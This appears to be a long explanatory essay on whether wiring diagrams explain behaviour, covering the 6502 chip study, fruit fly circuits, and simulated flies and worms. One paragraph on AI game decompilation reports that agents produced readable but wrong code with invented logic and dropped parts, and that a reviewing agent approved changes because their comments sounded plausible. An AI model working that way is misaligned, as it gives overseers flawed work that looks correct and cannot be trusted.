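*The Giant Hippocampus*, a 2026 paper on brains and AI, argues that the study lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs. Such a theory would surely have helped. Jonas drew a similar lesson at the time, telling Science News in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* that neuroscientists should push towards testable theories before collecting huge datasets. Jonas still saw a use for wiring diagrams. Biologists already have decades of theories about the senses and the control of movement, and Jonas expected anatomy to help them pick the right one.

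### Were the methods used fairly?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT in 2015, some listeners said they had thought of the same experiment years before, and others said it attacked a straw man. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Science News that the paper expressed "something that most thoughtful people believe but haven't said out loud". A harsher critic said the paper had only shown that Jonas was a bad experimentalist. Jonas reported that many neuroscientists agreed with the criticism of every method except the one they used themselves.

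Jonas and Kording describe their test as one of "naïve use", and argue that the results of such use matter because students learn these methods in ordinary courses and laboratories use them all the time. That is fair, but they applied each method once and stopped. Good experimentalists use each result to decide what to try next, as the biologists who studied proctolin in crabs did. A lesion that stops only Donkey Kong should prompt someone to ask what Donkey Kong does that the other games don't, but nobody on this project pursued the question. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against drawing conclusions from a single round of any of these analyses, but much weaker evidence about what a patient research programme would achieve.

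*Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (Wang and Kording, 2022), a later study of the same chip, shows how much the choice of method matters. Wang and Kording changed one transistor at a time and noted which others behaved differently over the next half-cycle of the clock. This gave them a list of true short-term causes, which the netlist couldn't provide because it doesn't show the direction of influence. They then trained a neural network on labeled pairs of transistors from half of the chip and tested whether it could find the causal pairs in the other half from recordings alone.

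Each method was scored by average precision, which is high if the pairs it ranks as most likely to be causal really are causal. A perfect ranking scores 1. In one stretch of recording, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal, so random guessing would score about 0.01. On Donkey Kong, Granger causality and simple correlation each averaged 0.13, and the trained network averaged 0.48. The network did about as well on the other two games, though it was trained only on Donkey Kong.

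The recordings evidently contained much more information about causes than the standard methods had extracted. But the network needed many examples of known causes from the same kind of system, which biologists rarely have. Its output is also a list of pairs, from which someone would still have to work out that the chip contains an adder.

In the ground truth that Wang and Kording collected, changing transistor 452 at one moment affected a large part of the chip, because that transistor influences a wire that carries the clock signal. At two earlier moments the same change affected only a few transistors, or almost none. Changing transistor 134 had no effect on any other transistor when they tested it, despite the wires that connect it to its neighbours. A chip's wiring never changes and nothing resembling dopamine acts on it. But here too the effect of one part on another depends on what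 the rest of the system is doing, so a single map of causes would have been wrong most of the time.

### Games as behaviour

Starting up a video game is an odd thing to study because it uses many parts of the chip at once, in an order that depends on how a programmer wrote the code. An engineer who wanted to find the adder would write a program that only adds. Jonas and Kording concede most of this. They say control over the exact code would have made the lesions far more meaningful, but they chose games because biologists can seldom get an animal to do one computation at a time.

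A questioner in *PLOS Science Wednesday* objected that lesions in monkeys can be more informative, because a monkey has many behaviours and a lesion may spoil reaching but leave grasping intact. Jonas answered that a microprocessor also has a wide range, since it can in principle compute anything, and that the worse problem with lesions in animals is that their brains recover and reorganise. But the experimenters limited the chip to three behaviours. With three hundred programs, chosen to differ in one operation at a time, the table of lesions would have looked very different, and transistors whose loss breaks every program with a carry would have stood out. *Neurophysiology practice and the complexity of sensory cortex* treats the chip study as a demonstration of overgeneralisation, in which a few conditions give a false picture of what a part does in general. The crab's pyloric rhythm presents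 the same difficulty between 7°C and 23°C.

### Differences between chips and brains

Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News. Brains vary in how they respond to the same situation, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and rewire themselves as they learn. Evolution produced them over millions of years, while a small team designed the 6502.

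Jonas and Kording answer that most of the differences make the chip easier to study than a brain. It has 3,510 transistors of one kind, it always does the same thing under the same conditions, and experimenters can reach all of it. If a method can't cope with that, they see little reason to trust it on a brain. This argument is persuasive for noise and the number of parts, but less so for spare circuits. The chip fails when any one of nearly half its transistors is stuck on, so a lesion study can distinguish very little among them.

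Sejnowski's best point is that a chip's software is separate from its hardware, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware". The three games ran on identical wiring and differed in the instructions stored in the cartridge, so no study of the netlist could have found Donkey Kong. A brain stores what it has learned largely in its connections, so its wiring diagram might reveal more about its particular behaviour than a chip's does. But the fetch-and-decode cycle is in the chip's hardware, so this difference does not explain why the methods failed to find it.

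Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes trained neural networks as a better test than the microprocessor, because they resemble brains more closely and nobody knows in advance how they work. When researchers already know how a system works, they may credit a method with conclusions that came from their own knowledge. Matching patterns to 25 known signals carries this risk. But this bias would have favoured the methods, so their poor results are more convincing.

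Researchers have nevertheless made modest use of the chip as a test case. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) lists the simulated 6502 among the datasets available for testing methods of finding causes.

### What an engineer would do with the netlist

Someone who knows digital electronics can work out a good part of the textbook account of a chip from its netlist. On a chip like the 6502, many wires stay at a high voltage unless a path of switched-on transistors connects them to ground. If such a path runs through two transistors in a row, the wire goes low only when both are on, which makes a NAND gate, the opposite of AND. If there are two separate paths with one transistor each, either transistor can pull the wire low, which makes a NOR gate. An engineer who recognizes these patterns can replace much of the transistor list with a shorter list of gates without knowing what the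 chip is for.

The next step takes more knowledge. Two gates that feed back into each other can store a digit, and eight copies side by side probably handle an eight-digit number. If a region looks like an adder, the engineer can test it. An eight-digit adder has 17 inputs, counting a carry from outside, so a simulator can try all 2¹⁷, or 131,072, possible combinations. A circuit that gives the right sum every time is an adder, regardless of its layout. Parts of the real chip are messier, because some transistors pass signals between wires instead of pulling a wire low, but the principle is the same.

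Jonas and Kording write that they could have searched for adders if they had known the microprocessor had them. They add that the searcher would have to understand binary numbers and be able to control a region's inputs and read its outputs. This is the clearest evidence that a complete wiring diagram can lead to understanding for someone who knows how each part responds, how the signals represent numbers, and what sorts of component to expect.

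Biologists have a good physical account of how a single neuron fires. But, as Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out, they don't know what the brain's modules are, or even whether it has the sort of hierarchy that lets an engineer move from transistors to gates to adders.

In 2026 programmers used AI to recover readable source code from finished video games on a large scale. Compiling source code into machine instructions discards most of the names and much of the structure, and volunteers used to need years to reconstruct a single game. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reported in October that decomp.dev, a website for such projects, was closing because AI had made the work so easy that the community around it had broken down. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* gives some of the credit to years of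 earlier human work and to better tools, but most of it to having an answer key. Many projects aim for source code that compiles to a byte-for-byte match of the original game, so an AI agent can check each attempt itself. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes a project that began without a proper check. In the first month, agents reconstructed about 80% of a shooting game, which launched and loaded its maps. Their code was extremely readable, but much of it was wrong because they had invented some of the logic and dropped other parts. An agent assigned to review the work accepted changes because the comments beside them sounded reasonable. Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic pass-or-fail test for every function. According to Tom's Hardware, in *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, 83% of the game's functions now match the original exactly.

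The agents had the same advantages as the engineer with the netlist, since they knew the language they were translating into and could test the result. But even an exact match doesn't show that the names and comments are right, because these normally leave no trace in the finished program. A function that calculates damage would still pass the test if an agent had labelled it as keeping score.

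## Fruit fly circuits explained with the help of a wiring diagram

An engineer who knows what an adder looks like and how to test one can find an adder in a netlist. Biologists have been in a similar position with a few of the abilities of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. They knew roughly what each circuit had to do, and the wiring then helped them work out how each circuit did this.

### Maps of a female and a male

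In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult female fruit fly's brain. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and experts corrected the tracing. The map contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, with a predicted transmitter for most neurons. It leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, accept that one could reasonably not call it a connectome for that reason. A map published in *Cell* in 2026 covers both the brain and the nerve cord of a male. Popular AI (2026), in *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, reports that it has about 166,700 neurons.

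Biologists worked out much of how the fly's sense of direction and motion vision work from maps of parts of the brain, before complete maps were available.

### A compass in the brain

In the 1990s, theorists proposed how a brain might track which way an animal is facing. They wanted to explain neurons in rats that fire only when the head points in a particular direction. They imagined these neurons arranged in a ring, called a ring attractor, with neighbours exciting each other and every active neuron inhibiting the whole ring. A patch of activity, or "bump", could then sustain itself anywhere on the ring, and its position would represent the animal's heading.

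A ring of eight on-off units is enough to show the idea. Each unit receives +1 from itself if it is on, +1 from each neighbour that is on, and −0.5 for every unit that is on anywhere in the ring. If the sum is above zero, the unit is on at the next step. Suppose units 3, 4 and 5 are on. Unit 4 receives 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and units 3 and 5 each receive 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so all three stay on. Units 2 and 6 each receive 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and stay off, as do the others. A bump at units 6, 7 and 8 would last just as well.

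To move the bump, the ring needs a second set of neurons that copy its activity one place along, but only while the animal is turning. Suppose that during a turn, each active unit also sends +1 to the next unit in the ring:

| | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | off | on | on | on | off | off |
| After one step | off | on | on | on | on | off |
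| After two steps | off | off | on | on | on | off |

The bump widens and then moves on by one place. A mirror-image set of neurons would move it the other way.

In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found a bump like this in flies. They recorded from neurons in a doughnut-shaped structure near the middle of the brain while the fly walked on a ball. One patch of the ring was active at a time, and it moved around the ring as the fly turned, even in darkness. Two years later, Jayaraman and other colleagues used light to create a bump at a different place on the ring, and the original bump disappeared. The theory predicts this, because the inhibition lets only one bump persist.

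Also in 2017, two teams identified neurons that shift the bump. These neurons receive the heading signal outside the ring and send it back one place to the side. One set shifts it clockwise and the other anticlockwise, and each is more active when the fly turns in one direction. Jonathan Green and colleagues moved the bump by stimulating some of these neurons.

Light microscopes had already revealed the sideways offset, but they show only which neurons overlap. Most models of the region had assumed that overlapping neurons were connected. Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman (2018), in *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, tested 70 pairs of cell types by stimulating one type and recording from the other. In 2020 Daniel Turner-Evans and colleagues used electron microscopy to find the synapses. The wiring included the arrangements that theorists had proposed for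 holding the bump in the dark, shifting it during turns and tying it to landmarks, along with recurrent connections that nobody had predicted.

In Marr's terms, researchers had a candidate algorithm before they had mapped the synapses, so they could check the wiring for the parts the algorithm required. Jonas and Kording deliberately studied the chip without a candidate algorithm.

### Which way things are moving

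A cell that receives input from only one point of an image can't detect which way an edge is moving. The fly's best-known motion detectors, the T4 and T5 neurons, combine signals from several neighbouring points. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and each type has four subtypes that respond most strongly to different directions.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried to predict what these cells and their neighbours do from the wiring and the task alone. They combined partial maps of the optic lobe, the part of the brain behind the eye, into a model with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The voltage *V* of each neuron follows

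*τ* d*V*/d*t* = −*V* + *V*_rest + *e* + Σ *ασN f*(*V*_sender)

*τ* sets how slowly the neuron responds, *V*_rest is its resting voltage, and *e* is the light signal, which only the eye's receptors receive. The sum is the total input from other neurons. *N* is the number of synapses in the map, and *σ* is the sign of their effect, +1 for excitation or −1 for inhibition, which is mostly inferred from gene activity. The unknown *α* is the strength of a single synapse. The function *f* is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it.

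Lappalainen and colleagues calculated how many unknown numbers they would have had to fit under different assumptions:

| Assumption added at each step | Unknown numbers |
|---|---|
| Any neuron may connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| Each cell type has the same wiring all over the eye | 3,046,355 |
| Connections reach no further than five columns of the eye | 384,605 |
| Only the cell types connected in the map are connected | about 55,000 |
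| Strength is proportional to the number of synapses | 734 |

The last two steps, which use the measured connections and synapse counts, shrink the problem about 500-fold. The first step shrinks it even more, but depends on the eye's unusually regular structure, in which the same small circuit repeats hundreds of times. A brain region without this repetition would leave far more to fit.

The researchers then trained the model to estimate motion in clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film, without using any recordings from flies. A second network converted the model's activity into directions and speeds. This second network received the activity from only one moment at a time, so it could not detect motion itself. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models, which ended up with different settings, and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies of real flies.

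Biologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to brightening or to darkening. The typical response across the ten models was correct for all 32, and the best model was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 detect direction and that the cells feeding into them do not. They incorrectly predicted how one of these input cells, Tm4, responds to brief flashes.

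In the best models, a T4 cell that detects upward motion receives fast excitation from the centre of its patch of the image and delayed inhibition from just above. A bright edge moving down crosses the upper point first, so the delayed inhibition arrives along with the excitation from the centre and cancels it. An edge moving up reaches the centre first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. This mechanism agrees with experiments on real T4 cells.

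The researchers removed one source of information at a time to find out what each contributed. Models with the full wiring but random settings still predicted whether a cell prefers brightening or darkening, though they did poorly on direction. Models trained on the task with only a list of which cell types connect predicted activity poorly. When given cell-by-cell connections but no synapse counts, they could predict that a cell detects direction, but not which direction it prefers.

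### What the wiring leaves open

The full wiring and the task together did not always determine which direction of motion a cell preferred. For T4c, the subtype that detects upward motion in real flies, the 50 models fell into three groups. In one group the cell preferred upward motion, in another downward, and in the third it had no preference. Their average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The downward group's error was thus less than half a percent higher than that of the correct group. The network that decodes the model's activity is trained alongside it, so it can presumably learn to decode a reversed signal as well as a normal one.

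The upward and downward groups also differed in how two of the cells that inhibit T4, Mi4 and Mi9, responded to light. In the upward group, Mi4 responded to brightening and Mi9 to darkening, as in real flies. These responses were reversed in the downward group. A researcher who measured T4c's preference could therefore reject the wrong models and learn how Mi4 and Mi9 respond without recording from either.

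Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar developed a general theory of this situation in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. In their setup, an artificial network, the teacher, stands for a brain. They train a second network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's activity. The student has exactly the same connections, but the properties of its neurons and synapses are unknown. They found that knowing the connections is often not enough to determine how a network that performs a given task behaves internally, because the student can do the task in a different way from the teacher. But recordings from a small number of the teacher's neurons can remove this ambiguity, and the theory helps to choose which neurons to record.

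A chain of two neurons helps show why a few recordings can reveal so much about a network. The first neuron multiplies its input by an unknown number *g*₁, and the second multiplies the first neuron's output by *g*₂. If an input of 1 must produce an output of 6, *g*₁ and *g*₂ could be any pair whose product is 6, such as 2 and 3. Recording from the first neuron determines *g*₁, and the task then determines *g*₂. In a large network, the known connections link many unknowns in this way, so a recording from one neuron can rule out settings for neurons far from it. Creamer's worm model, which predicted well once researchers fitted its connections to recordings, is an encouraging example from a real animal.

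Lappalainen and colleagues found that the ambiguity also depends on how many connections there are. They built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each one's activity from its connections and the task. The typical correlation between real and reconstructed responses fell from 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed to 0.38 when 80% did, because the denser networks had more connection strengths to guess and more ways to do the task. Adding even noisy measurements of those strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. Brains are sparsely connected, so their connectomes are more informative than the same kind of map would be for a densely connected network.

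### Feeding and grooming

A much simpler model also made good predictions. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated about 127,000 neurons from the FlyWire map. Every neuron followed the same rule, adding up its inputs, leaking charge, and firing when it reached a threshold. The researchers took the model's physical constants from earlier work, left one number free (the effect of a single synapse), and did not train the model.

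The researchers focused mainly on how a hungry fly extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, when it tastes sugar. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the model always made MN9 fire. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations.

Next, the team activated 106 cell types in real flies and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 of them, and 10 of those did produce it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, but four of those produced it too. Of all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested, 91% were correct. That figure makes the model look better than it is, because always guessing "no movement" would have been right for 92 of the 106 cell types. Excluding that experiment, 84% of the predictions were correct.

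Some of the model's correct predictions would have been hard to guess from the wiring diagram. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that triggers grooming, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that the first group would activate aBN1 strongly and the second would not, and recordings confirmed both predictions. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1. Silencing those three in the model allowed the second group to activate aBN1, but Shiu and colleagues had not yet tried this in flies.

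Randi and colleagues had much less success with a wiring-based simulation of the worm. But they asked how strongly each neuron would respond to every other, while Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a particular cell would affect a particular behaviour. A model can answer that correctly even when its estimates of response strength are far off. Shiu and colleagues also expect their model to fail in circuits that rely heavily on neuromodulation or extrasynaptic signals. It failed for a cell type called Usnea, which flies need in order to feed in response to sugar. When the researchers disabled a gene needed to make neuropeptides in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if the cell were silent, so its contribution probably depends on a peptide.

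Kyllmann and Keesey think that models this simple can make reliable predictions only about populations of neurons, not single cells. The feeding results are somewhat better, but they concern a short route from taste to muscle that biologists had studied for years.

### A rhythm for walking

Many animals can walk without input from the brain. Biologists have long supposed that the spinal cord or nerve cord contains a central pattern generator (CPG), a circuit that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input. The crab's pyloric circuit is a CPG, but nobody had identified the neurons that make up the walking CPG in any animal. The neurobiologist John Tuthill says in The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026) that textbook authors "just draw a circle and write CPG in it".

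Tuthill's group at the University of Washington found a candidate by simulating the fly's nerve cord, and Pugliese and colleagues published the work in *Nature* in October 2026. Tuthill's collaborator Bing Wen Brunton at first told him the simulation would never work. The map does not include the neurons' physical properties, so the team ran many simulations with different plausible values. They did not train the network to walk, yet most simulations gave similar results.

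The researchers activated the simulated descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, one at a time. Most produced no rhythm. The strongest rhythm came from DNg100, which biologists already knew could make flies walk forwards. The team then removed neurons from the simulation until the rhythm stopped, and found that a loop of three interneurons, two excitatory and one inhibitory, was enough to produce it.

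An imaginary loop of three on-off units shows how steady input can produce a rhythm. A excites B, B excites C, and C inhibits A. Each unit takes one step to respond, and a constant outside signal keeps A on unless C was on at the previous step.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off | off |
| 2 | on | on | off |
| 3 | on | on | on |
| 4 | off | on | on |
| 5 | off | off | on |
| 6 | off | off | off |
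| 7 | on | off | off |

The cycle then repeats for as long as the outside signal lasts. Biologists had usually expected walking to depend instead on two groups of neurons that inhibit each other and take turns being active. Rune Berg, a neuroscientist at the University of Copenhagen, told The Transmitter that the absence of mutual inhibition was "a bit surprising".

The team used light to stimulate the descending neurons in living flies. Stimulating DNg100 made the flies walk forwards, as expected. Stimulating another neuron, DNb08, made them wave their legs rhythmically. In the simulation, DNb08 drives a different circuit, which contains two of the three interneurons and three others. These experiments support the prediction that stimulating either neuron produces leg rhythms, but they do not establish that the three interneurons generate the rhythm of a walking fly. A direct test would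 be to silence each of the three while DNg100 is active and see whether the legs keep their rhythm.

Salil Bidaye's group at the Max Planck Florida Institute took the opposite approach, starting with experiments on flies and using the results to narrow its search through the connectome. The group removed flies' heads and reduced the feedback from their legs by placing the flies on a slippery surface, suspending them in the air or cutting their legs short. Stimulating DNg100 or either of two other descending neurons still produced walking movements. *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila* reports evidence that each leg has its own rhythm generator.

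That search led to a network of five neurons. Only one is in Tuthill's group of three, and two are in the DNb08 circuit. Neither team knows exactly why their answers differ. Tuthill's simulation does not coordinate the left and right legs, and only some of its motor neurons have a strong rhythm. Bidaye's tracing followed only direct connections from the descending neurons, so it may have missed part of the circuit. The overlap is good evidence that both teams are looking in the right place. But deleting neurons from a simulation shows only that the remaining neurons can produce a rhythm in that simulation, and the crab work suggests that other combinations could produce one too.

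### Why these cases worked

These researchers could ignore most of the brain because they each studied one ability with a fairly clear input and output, and used knowledge that the wiring diagram didn't contain. The compass researchers had a theory, and the motion vision researchers knew what task the circuit performs. For feeding and walking, biologists already knew which neurons start the behaviour and, for feeding, which motor neuron carries it out.

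Intervention was just as important for the compass and feeding circuits, where researchers stimulated or silenced neurons and checked the result against a specific prediction. Lappalainen and colleagues instead compared their motion model with existing recordings. The model predicts what many cells do, but this comparison is a weaker test than intervention of whether each cell has the role the model gives it.

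*Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) went further with less outside information. Seung, who had argued for connectomes against Movshon in 2012, used the optic lobe's wiring to predict that six cell types help the fly see shapes and that they respond to the orientation of an edge. These predictions are useful because experimenters can test them, but no one had done so when Seung published them. The Transmitter's *Fly taste connectome traces paths from sensation to action* (2026) likewise describes a new map of the taste system as a source of hypotheses about feeding.

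### What remains unexplained in the fly

Explanations of even the well-understood behaviours have large gaps. Shiu's model includes no internal states such as hunger, so it cannot explain why a fly that has just eaten responds differently to sugar than a hungry fly does. Lappalainen's model covers one of the many computations in the visual system and leaves out gap junctions and neuromodulators. Researchers have since connected models of this kind to simulated bodies, but explaining how a fly decides what to do next is a much larger problem than explaining how it takes a step.

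It is unclear whether biologists can understand the whole fly brain by studying one circuit at a time. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* uses a simple model of the fly's brain to argue that its activity divides into small, largely independent groups of neurons, even though short paths connect almost any two neurons. If so, researchers could study many circuits separately. *Distributed control circuits across a brain and cord connectome* (2026) describes circuits that would be harder to study separately. Sensory neurons mainly influence muscles and organs in their own part of the body, but long-range neurons link these local loops, and a single one is often in a position to affect several body parts. Both descriptions come from anatomy, so biologists would have to stimulate neurons throughout a living brain to learn how far signals spread.

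## Simulated animals that behave realistically without explaining the animal

Researchers can simulate an animal's whole nervous system, attach it to a simulated body and watch how it behaves. Even if the simulated animal moves like a real one, the wiring diagram may not explain the movement. In 2026, a simulated fly moved realistically with a worm's connectome in place of its own.

### Simulated worms

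People have tried to simulate *C. elegans* for about 30 years. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, an essay by a worm researcher, lists projects at the University of Oregon (around 1997), Sony (around 1998) and Hiroshima University (around 2004). OpenWorm, the best known, followed in the early 2010s. The essay describes all of them as failures and quotes an optimist who said they would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020.

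In 2024 a team in Beijing published BAAIWorm, a much more detailed simulation whose neurons have realistic shapes and ion channels. But it includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, and the essayist points out that the simulated worm can only zigzag forwards and cannot learn.

### Eon's fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off itself and then eats. Andregg (2026) announced it for the company in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* as "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Shiu and colleagues had reported the same percentage of correct predictions in 2024 for the brain model that Eon built on. Their tests did not involve a simulated body, so the figure is weak evidence of how accurately the fly in the video behaves.

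Two days later, Eon Systems published a more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). When the simulated fly touches sugar or dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's model. It then reads a few of the model's output neurons, such as DNa01 and DNa02 for steering and oDN1 for forward speed. These adjust separate leg controllers that programmers had already trained to imitate real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. The fly also has a simulated visual system, but Eon calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

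The connectome can therefore influence when the fly turns, grooms or feeds, but the trained controllers coordinate its six legs as it walks. Eon Systems compares the output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict much of what the car will do without simulating the engine. By the same analogy, the simulated fly would still walk like a fly if something other than the connectome were steering it.

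Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, made this objection in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He said that any random network connected to the same simulated body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail to tell whether its model was more accurate than a random network. Philip Shiu, who now runs engineering at Eon, largely agreed, and said the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Eon also warns in its own account against treating the simulated fly as proof that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

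### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

Bingni Brunton and John Tuthill, who had used a simulation to look for the fly's walking circuit, already knew of Eon's work because the company had once approached them about collaborating. They were building a deliberately absurd animal when Eon's video appeared, and they hurried to publish it. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a simulated fly body to the connectome of a worm. The simulation repeats the following cycle:

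1. 148 sensors in the fly's body report the angles of its legs and body and how fast these are changing.
2. The program sends random mixtures of these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. A neuron that detects smells in a real worm may receive information about a fly's knee.
3. Activity spreads through the worm's 302 neurons. The number of synapses sets the strength of each connection, and the sending neuron's transmitter sets its sign.
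4. An artificial neural network, the decoder, reads the worm's motor neurons and sends commands to 42 actuators in the fly's six legs.
5. A physics program calculates how the body moves, which changes the sensor readings.

The researchers trained only the decoder, using reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and adjusts its weights to earn a higher score. The score depended on how closely the legs followed recordings of real walking flies.

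The sphinx walked realistically, with convincing joint angles and leg coordination, even though worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than a worm has neurons. The worm's neurons were active in regular cycles. Brunton and colleagues attribute these cycles to feedback from the stepping legs, though someone could easily have mistaken them for a walking rhythm generated by the connectome. They conclude that the model reveals nothing about worms or flies, and that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity".

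### How the decoder can make up for the wrong wiring

A small calculation shows why the wiring may hardly matter. Suppose a leg with angle *a* and speed *v* needs the command −3*a* − *v* to move correctly. Two neurons, P and Q, each receive a fixed mixture of *a* and *v*, and a decoder must learn to produce the command from their activity.

| | One wiring | Another wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of P | *a* + *v* | 2*a* + *v* |
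| Activity of Q | *a* − *v* | *a* + *v* |
| What the decoder learns | −2P − Q | −2P + Q |
| Resulting command | −3*a* − *v* | −3*a* − *v* |
| Command after silencing P | −*a* + *v* | *a* + *v* |

The leg moves exactly the same way with either wiring because training finds a suitable decoder for each. Almost any other wiring would also work, unless P and Q carried the same mixture of angle and speed, in which case the decoder could not separate the two.

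Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome, but they did not test this. *eLife* published reviewers' comments with the paper in August. One reviewer asked for that test, using either a random network or a shuffled connectome. Another pointed out that worms wriggle rhythmically, so the decoder might have been using a real rhythm-generating circuit. A third suspected that the result would be harder to repeat with a behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. In its overall assessment, the journal called the work "valuable" and the evidence for its basic claim "solid", but asked for more analysis and a better description of the methods.

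Without that test, nobody can say whether the worm's wiring helped the sphinx walk. Either way, the sphinx walked realistically with a worm's connectome, so realistic walking cannot show that a model contains the wiring that makes a real fly walk.

### Worm wiring on other tasks

Engineers call a fixed network with a trained readout a reservoir computer. Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, measured how well the worm's connectome performs in this role. Their network had 297 neurons, and followed

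*x*(*t*+1) = (1 − *α*)*x*(*t*) + *α* tanh(*Wx*(*t*) + *W*_in *u*(*t*) + *b*)

where *x* is the activity of the neurons, *u* is the input and *W* contains the connectome. *α* sets how quickly activity changes, *b* is a constant push to each neuron, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Training changes only the readout.

One of their tests measured memory. The researchers used a readout to reconstruct the input from each of the previous 30 steps, and scored each reconstruction from 0 to 1. A network that perfectly retained the last three inputs and nothing earlier would score 3 in total. They repeated their tests with 96 combinations of settings, and compared the real connectome with versions with shuffled connections, shuffled strengths or both.

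All three kinds of shuffling raised the average scores, but performance depended less on the settings with the real wiring. Churchland and colleagues are cautious about the cause of the higher scores for two reasons. They rescaled every network so that feedback within it was equally strong by a standard measure, which amplified the shuffled networks more than the original. They also had to assign signs at random to 1,864 of the 3,604 connections. When they gave every connection the same strength but kept the signs, shuffling lowered the scores. The evidence is mixed, since *The Whale That Outswam Evolution* (Guragain, 2026) cites earlier work in which biological connectomes did better than random networks on several tasks. OpenWorm's *DD026 Reservoir Computing Validation* sets out five numerical predictions that could show that the worm's connectome doesn't work as a reservoir at all.

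The worm's circuit has also been useful in a robot. In *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed BAAIWorm's 136 neurons between a camera and a robot arm, and trained only the networks connecting the circuit to the camera and the arm. The arm succeeded in pushing a cup in 18 of 20 trials, and in 15 or 16 of 20 (75–80%) when the experimenters changed the lighting or disturbed the scene in other ways. When they replaced the worm circuit with standard artificial networks, success fell to 45% or less under every disturbance.

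The circuit evidently helped there. But Qian and colleagues did not test a simulated worm with shuffled wiring, so the benefit may have come from the detailed physics of the simulated neurons instead of how they were connected. Even clear evidence that the wiring helped would not explain anything a worm does, because worms don't push cups.

### Showing that the wiring matters

The third reviewer of the sphinx paper asked whether Brunton's team could have told from the trained model if it was meaningful, had they used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly. They could have scrambled the wiring to see whether the behaviour survived, compared the model's neural activity with recordings from flies, and silenced neurons that biologists have already silenced in real animals.

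Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran several tests of this kind. They simulated 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of a female fly, using the settings of Shiu's model without any training. Fixed rules turned smells and approaching objects into sensory activity, and motor activity into steps and turns. Twenty simulated flies searched for 32 odour sources in nine walled arenas.

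| Simulated fly | Average number of sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 |
| Connections shuffled, keeping each neuron's number of connections and their signs | 5.80 |
| Mushroom body (a centre for learning about smells) lesioned | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 |

When the researchers replayed the successful flies' leg commands with the senses switched off, the flies reached only 2% of the odour sources. This is much better evidence than a video of a walking fly, because it shows that finding the odours depended on both the wiring and the senses. The simulation still doesn't explain walking, since one of the fixed rules produces the steps. The lesion result is also weaker than it looks, because the turning rule uses the mushroom body's output, so damage there was bound to affect steering.

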